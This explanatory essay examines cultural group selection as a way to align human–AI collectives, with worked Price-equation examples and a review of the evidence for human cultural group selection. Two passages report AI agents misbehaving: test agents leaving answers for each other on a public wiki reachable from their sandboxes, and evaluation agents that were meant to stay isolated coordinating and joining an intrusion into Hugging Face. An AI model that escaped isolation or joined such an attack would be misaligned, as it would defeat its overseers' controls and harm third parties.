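# Cultural Norms and Selection Between Groups as a Way to Align Human–AI Collectives

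## What the proposal is and the argument for it

People cooperate in groups much larger than a family partly because they learn norms from one another. Norms are shared rules of behaviour that members of a group expect each other to follow and may enforce. According to the theory of cultural group selection, groups with cooperative norms did better than groups without them, and the cooperative norms then spread through conquest, migration or imitation. Several researchers want to engineer the same process in groups of people and AI systems, so that members copy and keep cooperative behaviour. They aim to align whole collectives as well as single AI models, where alignment here means behaviour that serves the people it affects.

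Take a firm in which two employees and two AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own, all draw on one outside data service. Such a group, with both people and AI agents in it, is a mixed group. The service accepts only so many requests an hour, and when the four send too many it slows down for everybody. Each member can hold back or grab. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, start from a similar case, in which the AI assistants of many different users share one service, and model such problems with standard games. In one of these, the public goods game, every member receives *k* × *c* / *n*, where *n* is the size of the group, *c* the number who hold back and *k* the factor by which their restraint pays off. A member who grabs gets 1 on top. With four members and *k* = 2, the payoffs are these:

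| Members who hold back | Payoff to each who holds back | Payoff to each who grabs | Total for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

A member who switches from holding back to grabbing gains 0.5, whatever the others do. So everyone grabs and ends up with 1, though each would get 2 if everyone held back. This is a social dilemma. The temptation to grab grows with the size of the group, because each member gets back a smaller share of the benefit from their own restraint. In a group of 64, the gain from grabbing is about 0.97.

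An employee's payoff might be finished work, which leads to pay or standing. An AI agent's payoff is whatever the operators measure when they decide which agents to keep running and whose instructions to reuse.

Even if nobody in this firm is malicious, an AI agent that faithfully serves the one employee who gave it a task has good reason to grab shared resources. The central point of *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, is that agents that are each well aligned can still produce unsafe results together when they share something finite, such as computing power, a public database or an open-source codebase.

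### What a cultural overlay is

The firm could solve this problem with a norm. Suppose its members agree that nobody sends bulk requests before noon, and that anyone who does goes to the back of the queue the next day. If a day at the back lowers a member's payoff by more than 0.5, everyone is better off holding back. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the general argument that subtracting a large enough sanction from the payoff of a harmful action turns the outcome that is best for the group into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no member gains by changing course alone.

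The noon rule, the penalty and the job of watching the queue together make up a cultural overlay, a set of socially transmitted norms, roles and sanctions that change how agents behave without changing their built-in dispositions. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term. Researchers who work on the idea use the terms "institutions", "normative infrastructure" or "alignment operators", which have slightly different meanings.

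Training an AI system's values changes the model itself, so the result goes wherever the model goes, while an overlay works only as long as the agent is in a group that maintains it. *Altared Environments* draws this contrast when it criticizes alignment research for mostly trying to embed norms in the AI and neglecting the shared, enforced rules that keep human cooperation stable. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) is a less clear case. It studies agents that learn from human rewards how to weigh a task against a rule of conduct, and pass what they have learned to their copies. The agents learn from a social source, but the learning changes their own policies, so the method belongs with training.

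A fixed technical restriction, such as a hard cap on each account's requests, removes the choice altogether. Brennan and colleagues point out that later experience cannot wear down a built-in prohibition, but it also cannot correct a mistaken one. An overlay leaves the forbidden act possible, so members can break the noon rule, but they can also revise it when the service gets faster.

A state makes law and enforces it on people and companies from outside the group, whereas the members of the firm teach the noon rule to one another and enforce it themselves. The two still depend on each other, since someone has to answer for what an AI agent does. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, says this must be an identifiable human or organisation, with records of what the agent did and which model it ran on.

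People can remember norms, but many AI agents start each task with no memory of the last, so their norms have to be stored outside them. The simplest way to do this is with a standing instruction, text that an agent receives before every task. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which language-model agents harvest a shared resource. Each agent proposes a norm in ordinary words, the agents vote on the proposals, and every agent receives the winning text, word for word, in the next round.

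Shared records can do the same job without a vote or a designer. In June 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI discovered that a small public wiki accepted edits from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they ran, and began leaving answers there for one another. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, traced 1,201 of the usernames through the full edit log. Newcomers copied what was visible roughly in proportion to how common it was. If two in ten of the last thirty usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. When one wording was more common on the page in front of an agent and another was more common in recent use across the wiki, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. The log does not record what each agent read, so the copying is an inference from the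 close match between what was visible and what the agent wrote.

The remaining carriers are reputations, protocols and roles, and Törnberg shows how they might work together in a scientific journal for AI agents that do research. The protocol, a set procedure for interacting, is a system of credits that operators earn when their agents write adequate reviews and spend when their agents submit papers. Agents with a good record of past decisions become editors. Reputation is the weak point, because operators can escape an agent's bad record by copying the agent, replacing it or running it under a new name.

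Overlays also form where nobody wants them. About 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 were supposed to work in isolation. As Törnberg recounts, they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Groups of agents will apparently develop some culture in any case, and the proposal concerns which culture survives.

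### Variation, inheritance and selection

An overlay can evolve if it varies, if others inherit it and if some versions do better than others. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sets out these conditions for culture in general. Variation means that different traits exist side by side, as when one firm has a noon rule and another lets everyone grab. Inheritance, or transmission in the paper's terms, means that traits pass from one individual to another by observation or teaching. Selection means that some traits become more common because more individuals adopt them.

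They argue more broadly that machines now take part in all three, and they call the result machine culture, defined as "culture mediated or generated by machines". Their clearest example is the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that, by the program's estimate, a human would play once in 10,000 times. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after that match. Players copied some of the program's moves and also began to find new ones that neither humans nor the program had played before. The machine thus supplied variation that people inherited. Selection runs both ways, since recommendation systems choose what people see, and people choose which chatbots to use and which of their answers to reward.

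AI systems also have a kind of inheritance that people lack, because an operator can copy a successful agent outright. A series of systems linked by copying is an AI lineage, and the behavior that best helps a lineage grow can differ from the behavior most likely to make any one copy succeed. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the environment rewards finishing a task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. A copy that always pursues the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage made up only of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% obey the rule, even though the average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

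In groups that learn from each other, selection often works through payoff-biased imitation: copying others with a probability that rises with how well they are doing. Willis and colleagues use a common formula for it, as do Gupta and colleagues and Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, a study of how people choose to use AI. A member looks at someone at random and copies that person's behaviour with probability

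1 / (1 + e^(−δ × (their payoff − own payoff)))

where δ sets how strongly payoffs matter. At equal payoffs the chance is one half.

In the firm example, three members hold back and earn 1.5 each, while one grabs and earns 2.5. With δ = 1, a restrained member who looks at the grabber switches with probability 0.73, and the grabber who looks at a restrained colleague switches with probability 0.27, so grabbing spreads. This is within-group selection, the spread of behaviours that earn a member more than others in the same group.

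Now suppose people can compare themselves with members of other firms. In one firm everyone grabs and earns 1, and in another everyone holds back and earns 2. The gap is again 1 and the probability of copying is again 0.73, but this time restraint spreads. This is between-group selection, in which behaviours spread because the groups where they are common do better. Whether the same copying rule helps or harms the firm therefore depends on whom members compare themselves with. That depends on the group boundary, which is the degree to which members learn from and interact with their own group rather than outsiders.

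Language-model agents don't have to follow such a formula. In the simulations of Gupta and colleagues, they read a description of how their peers have done and adjust in their own way. Copying also doesn't always track success, and when it doesn't, behaviors are inherited without being selected for what works. The agents on the wiki, for example, chose pages because the pages were visible at that moment, and the number of agents already there made little difference.

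### The argument in five premises

The fullest statement of the proposal for firms comes from Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, who combines multilevel selection (selection analysed as the sum of its within-group and between-group parts) with the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage common resources. Put together with the hopes of Brinkmann and colleagues, the case comes to this:

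1. Selection between groups can favour behaviour that costs the individual. Restraint costs a member of the firm 0.5, yet a firm of restrained members earns twice as much as a firm of grabbers.
2. Human norms of cooperation spread partly in this way, so the process has worked at least once, and in large societies.
3. Mixed groups have the variation, inheritance and differential success that the process needs. Harré likens a firm's routines to genes, and treats AI agents as replicating units under selection for accurate prediction and profit.
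4. Designers can shift the balance towards the group level. Harré's tools are Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions, among them clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties that rise with repeated offences. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, adds that cultural practices can impose from outside the heritable differences between groups on which selection acts.
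5. What succeeds at group level is good for people.

If all five hold, designers can arrange how mixed groups compete and what they copy from each other so that human–AI collectives serve people.

Without the first or third premise, there is no process to engineer, and without the fourth, the process runs but nobody can steer it. The second premise provides a precedent, and if it were false the case would be weaker but not defeated, since engineers sometimes build things that have no precedent. Only the fifth premise connects the process to alignment, because the other four could all be true of firms that cooperate very well to cheat their customers.

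Brinkmann and colleagues defend the conclusion most directly. In their closing passage, they propose engineering selection among machine-augmented organisations as a way of "ensuring human survival and agency in the long run". *Concept 3*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Brinkmann works, likewise forecasts that competition between "hybrid human–machine collectives" will shape human progress. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. They want to use models of mixed populations to steer the effects of AI, and they cite results in which a small share of AI agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation.

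Few people work on this proposal. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that there are five to ten full-time researchers across all approaches that look beyond the single AI agent, including related programmes such as "organic alignment". Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes organic alignment as members of an interdependent group adopting the group's flourishing as a shared goal.

Hendrycks (2023), the main sceptic, starts from the same Darwinian logic in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* but expects it to favour selfish AI agents with little regard for humans. He too, however, counts institutions that encourage cooperation among the remedies. Brennan and colleagues cast doubt on the fifth premise in particular by noting that a badly designed or manipulated environment can teach agents to behave badly just as effectively as a good one teaches them to behave well.

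## How competition between groups can favour costly cooperation

The first premise, that selection between groups can favour behaviour that costs the individual, was unpopular among biologists for decades. In the first half of the twentieth century, many biologists explained traits as good for the group or the species without asking how such traits could spread. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected that selfish individuals would usually invade a group of altruists and take it over. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, Martins and Nomura (2026) recount that most biologists concluded that selection between groups could prevail only in unusual circumstances, when groups were small, migration was low, and whole groups died out or reproduced at different rates.

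The premise returned in a more careful form, largely because of an equation that George Price published in 1970 and extended two years later. The equation separates the effects of selection within groups from those of selection between groups, so anyone with the relevant data can see which is larger.

### The Price equation

Take a population divided into groups. Some members are cooperators, who pay a cost to produce a benefit that their whole group shares, as the employee does who holds back from the data service. The rest are defectors, who pay nothing and enjoy the benefit anyway. Let *x* be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, so that the average of *x* in a group is its share of cooperators. Let *w* be fitness, which in biology means number of offspring. For a learned behaviour it means the number of people in the next round who take after that individual. With *i* for the individual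 and *j* for the group, the equation is

*w̄* Δ*x̄* = Cov(*w*ⱼ, *x*ⱼ) + E[Cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *x*ᵢⱼ)]

On the left, Δ*x̄* is the change in the overall share of cooperators, and *w̄* is the average fitness of the population. The equation multiplies the change by *w̄* because a lead of one offspring changes that share less when the average is twelve offspring than when it is two.

The first term on the right is the between-group part. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. To calculate it, take how far each quantity lies from its average, multiply the two distances, and average the products. Here the two quantities are a group's mean fitness and its share of cooperators, so the term is positive if groups with more cooperators do better. (Larger groups count for more in the average.)

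The second, within-group term is the covariance between fitness and cooperation among the members of each group, averaged over the groups (E stands for that average). This term is negative because defectors always do better than the cooperators in their group. Cooperation spreads if the first term outweighs the second.

Price's full equation also has a transmission term, which captures any systematic difference between parents and offspring (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). The version above leaves this term out, which means assuming that everyone who learns from a cooperator becomes a cooperator.

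### A worked example

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In the first, 80% cooperate, and in the second, 20% do. Each person's fitness is 10, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in their group, minus 1 if they cooperate.

In the first group, cooperators have a fitness of 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 and defectors have 14. The 80 cooperators leave 1,040 successors and the 20 defectors leave 280, so the share of cooperators falls from 80% to 78.8%. In the second group, cooperators have a fitness of 10 and defectors have 11, which gives 200 and 880 successors, so the share falls from 20% to 18.5%. Although the share of cooperators falls within each group, it rises from 50% to 51.7% across the two groups combined, which now contain 1,240 cooperators out of 2,400.

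This happens because the first group grew faster. It produced 1,320 of the 2,400 successors, and most of those 1,320 are cooperators. The result is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup can reverse when the subgroups are combined.

The Price equation gives the same result. The groups' mean fitnesses, 13.2 and 10.8, are 1.2 above and below the average of 12, and their shares of cooperators are 0.3 above and below the average of 0.5. The between-group term is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Within each group, cooperating lowers fitness by 1, so the covariance is −1 times the variance in cooperation, or −(0.8 × 0.2) = −0.16. The two terms sum to 0.20, and dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the share of cooperators.

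Now make the groups more alike, with 60% cooperators in one and 40% in the other, and change nothing else.

| | Groups start at 80% and 20% | Groups start at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in each group afterwards | 78.8% and 18.5% | 58.1% and 37.9% |
| Cooperators overall, before and after | 50% and 51.7% | 50% and 48.3% |
| Between-group term | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Within-group term | −0.16 | −0.24 |
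| Mean fitness | 12 | 12 |

The costs and benefits of cooperating are the same in both columns, and so is the total number of cooperators. The columns differ only in how the cooperators are spread across the groups, and this difference determines whether cooperation rises or falls.

The margin is thin even in the favourable case. Suppose that 5% of those who learn from cooperators become defectors, through misunderstanding or temptation, and that no one who learns from a defector becomes a cooperator. Then 62 of the 1,240 new cooperators are lost, and the overall share of cooperators drops to 49.1%. So a fairly small bias in how people learn a norm can cancel the effect of selection between groups.

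### How different the groups have to be

*Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) uses the same kind of fitness function, with a benefit *b* and a cost *c* (5 and 1 in the example). Its supplementary materials set out the general condition in a few lines.

A group's mean fitness rises by *b* − *c* as its share of cooperators goes from 0 to 1. The between-group term is therefore (*b* − *c*) times the variance between groups, meaning the variance of the groups' shares. Inside a group everyone gets the same benefit, and members differ only in whether they pay *c*, so the within-group term is −*c* times the average variance within groups. The variance between groups and the average variance within them add up to the total variance. Put these together and the equation becomes

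*w̄* Δ*x̄* = total variance × (*bF* − *c*)

where *F* is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. An *F* of 0 means that all groups have the same mix, and an *F* of 1 means that every group is uniform. Cooperation spreads when

*F* > *c*/*b*

In the example *c*/*b* is 0.2. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases. With groups at 80% and 20%, the variance between them is 0.3² = 0.09, so *F* is 0.36 and cooperation gains. With groups at 60% and 40% it is 0.1² = 0.01, so *F* is 0.04 and cooperation loses. (That these values equal the between-group terms in the table is an accident of the numbers chosen.)

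The condition is more intuitive if *F* is read as the difference between the share of cooperators in the average cooperator's group and the share in the average defector's group. With groups at 80% and 20%, the average cooperator lives in a group where 68% cooperate, because most cooperators live in the first group. The average defector lives in a group where 32% do, so *F* is 0.36. Cooperators therefore receive on average 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 more from their groups than defectors do, and lose 1 by cooperating. Their average fitness is higher, at 12.4 against 11.6, even though in each group they do worse than the defectors.

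For the four-member firm in the first section, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so *F* would have to exceed 0.5, meaning that more than half of all the variation in restraint would have to be between firms. This is a high threshold, although researchers generally find much larger values of *F* for cultural traits in human populations than for genetic ones.

In the examples so far, the cost of cooperating is the same however many others cooperate. The condition changes when cooperating benefits the individual once enough others join in, as it does in many real situations. A standard model is the stag hunt, in which catching a stag takes a group but anyone can catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth 5 and a hare 3, hunting stag is the better choice once more than 60% of the group does it. Beheim and Bell show that when stag hunters are rare in the whole population, they can spread only if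 *F* is above 0.6. Once they make up more than 60% of the population, they spread at any value of *F*, even zero. A norm with a penalty attached, such as the firm's noon rule, can work like this if the penalty is effective only when enough colleagues enforce it. Differences between groups are then needed for the norm to become established, but it can persist without them afterwards.

In some games, a higher *F* hinders the better behaviour. Suppose there are two norms, each of which benefits people only when they interact with others who share it, and one makes everybody better off than the other. While the better norm is rare, separation between groups helps it become established in some of them. Once it is common, separation hinders its spread by protecting groups that still follow the worse norm. Anyone who wants to engineer the process would therefore need to know which game the members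 are playing before deciding how separate to keep the groups.

### What wears the differences down

Migration reduces *F* directly. Suppose that in each round a random tenth of each group goes into a common pool, and each group gets the same number back at random. The first group loses 8 cooperators and 2 defectors and gets about 5 of each in return, so its share of cooperators falls from 80% to 77%, while the second group's rises from 20% to 23%. After three such rounds *F* has fallen from 0.36 to 0.19, just below the threshold, before counting the effect of selection. Cooperators end up spending more of their effort on defectors, even if nobody behaves worse.

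Schonmann, Vicente and Boyd (2012) conclude that in linear public goods games, where each further contribution adds the same amount, cooperation succeeds only if members can recognise others like themselves, the cost is tiny compared with the benefit, or few individuals move between groups.

Random regrouping is even less favourable to cooperation. If many groups of size *n* form at random from a large population, some will have more cooperators than others by luck, but *F* averages only 1/*n*. For groups of 100 that is 0.01, far below 0.2. For firms of four it is 0.25, half of what the firm example needs. With *F* at 1/*n*, the condition becomes *b*/*n* > *c*, where *b*/*n* is the part of the benefit that cooperators get back from their own contribution. Random groups therefore favour cooperation only when it already benefits the cooperator, in which case there is no social dilemma.

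Sealing the groups off from each other only delays the loss of cooperation. If nobody moves between the two groups in the worked example, the overall share of cooperators rises for eight generations, to about 59%. By then roughly five in six members of the population belong to the first group. Defectors have been gaining inside that group the whole time, and the second group has shrunk so much that outcompeting it no longer makes up for their gains. Cooperation then falls towards zero. Selection between groups reduces the differences it depends on, so something has to keep renewing them for cooperation to last.

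One way to keep groups different is to start each new group from very few individuals. If each group starts from a single member, it begins as all cooperators or all defectors, and *F* is 1. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* reports experiments and a model in which cooperators destroy themselves to help the others. When the population split into groups with similar starting mixes, the Price equation gave a negative value and the cooperators could not persist. They could persist when new groups started from very few individuals, with a tipping point at an average of about 1.5 per group. Few human organisations start that small, and even fewer stay uniform as they grow, so the proposal would need some other source of lasting differences between groups, such as norms that newcomers adopt when they join.

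In some games, altruism can evolve despite high migration. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) describes a model in which, each generation, groups compete with each other, members compete within their groups, and then a fixed share of individuals moves at random. It criticises most earlier work for studying only the linear public goods game, a very special case. If members can make their contributions depend on how many others contribute, altruists in a group with too few of them stop contributing, while those in groups that happen to have enough continue to gain large benefits. This conditional altruism can spread even when it starts out rare and there is a good deal of movement between groups.

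### Groups that split, and two kinds of multilevel selection

In the worked example, groups grow but never produce new groups. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak added that step in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). Members of a group meet one another in pairs, and a cooperator pays *c* to give the partner *b*. Members who earn more reproduce more, and their offspring join the same group. When a group outgrows its maximum size *n*, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it divides its members at random into two new groups instead, and some other group dies out, so that the number of groups stays at *m*. Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours cooperation if

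*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

Here, "favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to eventually take over the whole population than a newcomer whose behaviour affects no one.

Groups rarely split, so each has usually become all cooperators or all defectors by the time it does. Groups of cooperators fill up faster and so split more often. Cooperation is hard to establish because a lone cooperator or its descendants must first take over a group in which they are at a disadvantage. This disadvantage adds up more in larger groups, so a larger *n* works against cooperation. Having more groups helps because it increases competition between groups, where cooperators have the advantage. If the benefit is five times the cost, selection favours cooperation only when there are more than 25 groups if each holds up to 100 members, and more than 250 if each holds up to 1,000.

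The formula holds under fairly strict assumptions: groups are many and large, they rarely split, nobody migrates, and selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. Migration would make it harder for selection to favour cooperation, because defectors could enter groups of cooperators without having to arise there. The condition is best taken as a proof that the process can work and a rough indication of what helps, not as a way to calculate an outcome from the number of firms in an industry.

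The model also combines two processes that biologists often keep apart, which Martins and Nomura call multilevel selection I and II. Multilevel selection I changes how common a trait is among individuals. Groups matter because they affect how well their members do, and a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, as in the worked example. Multilevel selection II changes how common a type of group is, and a group's fitness is how long it lasts or how many new groups it produces. Of the 81 studies that Martins and Nomura could compare on this point, 36 dealt with the first kind, 36 with the second and 9 with both.

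A firm can succeed in the first sense and fail in the second. Its people might be so good that the rest of the industry hires them and copies their habits, and the firm might still go bankrupt. A proposal to let successful groups spread their norms has to specify which kind of success counts, because the two kinds can favour different norms.

Measuring the first kind is also difficult when members differ. In an earlier paper, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner warns that the total reproductive success of a heterogeneous group may be meaningless. Adding up employees and copies of software agents would have the same problem.

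### Is group selection just kin selection?

The condition *F* > *c*/*b* has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton proposed that altruism evolves when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the genetic relatedness between the altruist and whoever benefits. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread by helping copies of itself. This is known as kin selection. The two conditions are identical if *r* is replaced with *F*, a connection Hamilton made in 1975.

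Many biologists concluded that group selection is kin selection written in different notation. In the worked example, for instance, the total effect of selection was 0.20. The group-selection account splits this into 0.36 between groups and −0.16 within them. The kin-selection account leaves out the groups and is based on how cooperating affects individuals across the whole population. It splits the same 0.20 into −0.25 for the cost of cooperating and 0.45 for the extra benefits that cooperators receive because they tend to live among other cooperators. Both splits are correct, and they must add up to the same total. Gardner therefore thinks that "a fierce, decades-long debate had been largely over nothing".

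If Gardner is right that group selection and kin selection are equivalent, competition between groups cannot produce cooperation where kin selection would not favour it. This rules out cases where cooperators benefit no more than defectors from other cooperators. The equivalence also means that a critic cannot dismiss the proposal merely by pointing out that group selection is "really" kin selection, since the condition for cooperation is the same under either description.

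The comparison also holds when members of a firm are not genetically related, because in the condition for a learned norm, *r* only has to measure how much more often people who hold the norm interact with others who hold it. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, considers whether to call such people kin and finds both answers legitimate. People who learned an idea from the same teacher resemble relatives because they inherited it from a common source, while people who came to the idea separately and then sought each other out have no such source.

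Van Veelen nonetheless rejects the equivalence as a general claim. He describes himself as agnostic about group selection, and his objection is mathematical. Hamilton's rule works for linear models, in which each additional cooperator makes the same difference, but often that difference varies. If the data service in the firm example recovered only when at least three of the four members held back, one member's restraint would achieve nothing in some groups and a great deal in others, so there would be no single *b* to put into the rule. One can always calculate values of *b* and *c* afterwards that make the rule hold, but they change whenever the make-up of the population does, and they no longer describe the actual cost or benefit of anyone's behaviour.

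Most specialists take a position between Gardner's and van Veelen's. Of the 68 studies in Martins and Nomura's review that discuss equivalence in substance, 12 affirm it without qualification, 3 reject it, and the other 53 accept it only for certain cases or deny that it makes the two explanations the same. One person did all the coding, so the exact counts may not be reliable, but the majority is large enough that a fair number of errors would not change the overall pattern. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) suggests that kin selection is better suited to working out where evolution will end up, and multilevel selection to following how it gets there. Multilevel selection is therefore the more natural choice for people who want to steer the process, because it directly includes things they could change, such as who learns from whom and how groups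 compete.

The equivalence also doesn't show who benefits in the end. Martins and Nomura sorted the 94 studies by their main question, and none fell into the category of who benefits from the evolutionary process.

### An identity that needs a causal model

The Price equation is always true because it follows from the definitions of averages and covariances. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but thinks the footballer's answer is useful to someone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. On this view, the equation defines selection but doesn't predict what it will do.

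So a positive between-group term does not show that belonging to a group affects anyone's fitness. Suppose the two groups of 100 contain 80% and 20% fast typists instead of cooperators, and that typing fast adds 1 to the typist's own fitness and has no effect on anyone else's. The groups' mean fitnesses are now 10.8 and 10.2. The between-group term is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the within-group term is 0.16. More than a third of the total seems to come from selection between groups, even though nobody's fitness depends on their group and the first group does better only because it has more fast typists.

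A method called contextual analysis avoids this mistake. It separately estimates how a member's fitness depends on its own trait and on the make-up of its group. The estimated group effect is zero for the typists and 5 in the cooperation example. Gardner objects that this no longer measures group selection, because it treats the individual as the thing that selection acts on. Martins and Nomura seem right in their more practical view that either method can reveal causes if its terms match how the system works, though neither method can show by itself that they do.

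The same problem affects the numbers that go into the equation. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that there are many Price-like equations, one for every statistical model of how fitness depends on behaviour, all equally true of any data. He generated artificial data in which the number of offspring depended only on the square of a trait, then applied the equation that assumes a linear relationship. The equation held exactly, but it gave a linear effect of 0.98 when the true linear effect was zero. He recommends first finding out what form the relationship takes, then choosing the equation to match. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on his paper, points out that even then the method does not predict the outcome of selection, which the user has to supply.

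Harré builds his framework for firms with AI agents on this equation, adding terms for the AI members. He counts it as an advantage that an equation "based solely on covariances" needs no assumptions about causes. That is an advantage when describing what has already happened in a firm, but a designer needs those assumptions to predict what will happen if the firm changes its rules.

For the two groups of 100, the equation gives the same result for the first generation whatever happens next, but the long-term outcome depends on how later groups form. If the groups stay sealed, cooperation eventually dies out. If every later group instead grows from a single member, groups of cooperators have a fitness of 14, compared with 10 for groups of defectors, and cooperation takes over the population.

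## Whether human cooperation arose this way

Selection between groups needs lasting differences between them, but people constantly blur those differences by moving, trading and marrying across group lines. This much mixing leaves neighbouring populations genetically very similar. Differences in norms can survive mixing better, because someone who marries into another group keeps their genes but can learn its norms.

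Charles Darwin outlined this idea in *The Descent of Man*, where he wrote that a tribe with many loyal and brave members, willing to help each other even at their own expense, "would be victorious over most other tribes". Since the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have developed a version in which groups differ in what their members learn. If they are right, the second premise holds, and humans have already been through the process that the proposal would engineer.

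### How norms survive migration

One thing that keeps groups different is conformist transmission, a tendency to copy the majority even more often than its size would lead one to expect. Take the two groups from the previous section, with 80% and 20% cooperators. One round of migration, in which a tenth of each group passed through a common pool, brought them to 77% and 23%. If everyone then copied one person at random, the first group would stay at 77% until the next round lowered it again. Suppose instead that three in ten members look at three people and do what most of them do, while the rest copy one person at random. The first group climbs back to almost 80%, and the second drops from 23% to almost 20%. Over many rounds they settle near 78% and 22%. *F*, the share of variation that lies between groups, is then about 0.32, well above the 0.2 that cooperation needed in that example. (Like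 the earlier migration figures, these leave out selection.)

Conformity reinforces whatever the majority does. It holds the second group at 22% as firmly as the first at 78%, so it preserves differences between the groups without favouring cooperation.

Punishment has a similar effect. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that a group can sustain almost any behaviour, useful or harmful, if punishing is a small burden and being punished is a large one. The firm with the noon rule could just as well have penalised anyone who held back. Groups in identical circumstances can therefore end up with different norms through accidents of history, and a newcomer with other habits soon has reason to drop them. But punishing is still a burden, and members can leave it to others. A group can respond by punishing those who fail to punish, or by letting enforcers keep the fines.

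Ethnic markers such as dialect, dress and religious symbols influence whom people learn from. An accent is easier to notice than a norm, and a learner who prefers teachers with a familiar accent will mostly pick up local norms and ignore those of migrants. Preschool children show this preference. In the proposal's terms, markers strengthen the group boundary, and a firm's private jargon may have a similar but smaller effect.

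### Three ways for a norm to spread

The most violent route is conquest or collapse. A group whose norms serve it badly loses a war, falls apart or fails to replace its members, and another group takes its place. Members of the losing group need not die, because the winners may absorb them. In East Africa, the Nuer were better organised for war than the neighbouring Dinka and expanded into their territory, and many Dinka became Nuer.

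People can also leave a group that works badly for one that works well, and adopt the new group's norms. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, participants readily left groups that could not punish free-riders for groups that could. Such migration has the opposite effect to the random mixing in the previous section, where newcomers kept their old behaviour.

Finally, one group can imitate another. British firms founded the synthetic dye industry in the nineteenth century, but German firms dominated the world market by 1900. The German firms had persuaded their provincial governments to pay for research chemists at universities, then hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. British and American firms, universities and governments later copied these laboratories on a large scale.

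How a norm spreads between groups depends partly on whether outsiders can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts two innovations among groups of lobster fishers. Radios can spread by imitation because their antennas are visible on the boats. Outsiders cannot see a good bookkeeping system, so it may spread only because groups without one fail. Most institutions are more like bookkeeping. They consist of many interdependent rules and work only once enough people follow them, so nobody can try out an institution alone. This preserves differences between groups but also slows the imitation of good institutions.

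### What the evidence amounts to

Richerson and colleagues published the fullest review of the evidence in 2016. They reasoned that if the theory is true, people should inherit norms from their own group, norms should differ between groups, and those differences should affect which groups succeed.

There is good evidence that societies hand down customs. One analysis of 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies used language group as a proxy for descent and found that descent had a strong effect on family and kinship customs. But the analysis can't show that competition between groups selected those customs.

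Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) measured how much neighbouring populations differ culturally by calculating *F* from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs and values. This cultural *F* was roughly ten times the genetic *F* from a classic study of human populations. Richerson's review extended the calculation to political, ethnic, religious and regional groups, where *F* was consistently above 0.01 and in some cases above 0.6.

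Where a norm falls in that range greatly affects whether it can spread. Under the condition from the previous section, a norm with an *F* of 0.6 can spread if the benefit to the group is a little under twice the loss to the individual, but with an *F* of 0.01 the benefit has to be more than a hundred times the loss. A norm can therefore have an *F* ten times that of genes and still be unlikely to spread. Economists who analysed World Values Survey answers by ethnic group found that only 1–2% of the variation in cultural norms lay between groups, which is near the bottom of the range. Some of the apparent difference between groups may also come from gradual change over distance, with no boundary for selection to act on.

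Another problem is that what people say in surveys may differ from what they do. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. If stated norms can differ from behaviour in this way, a high *F* for survey answers overstates the variation on which selection can act.

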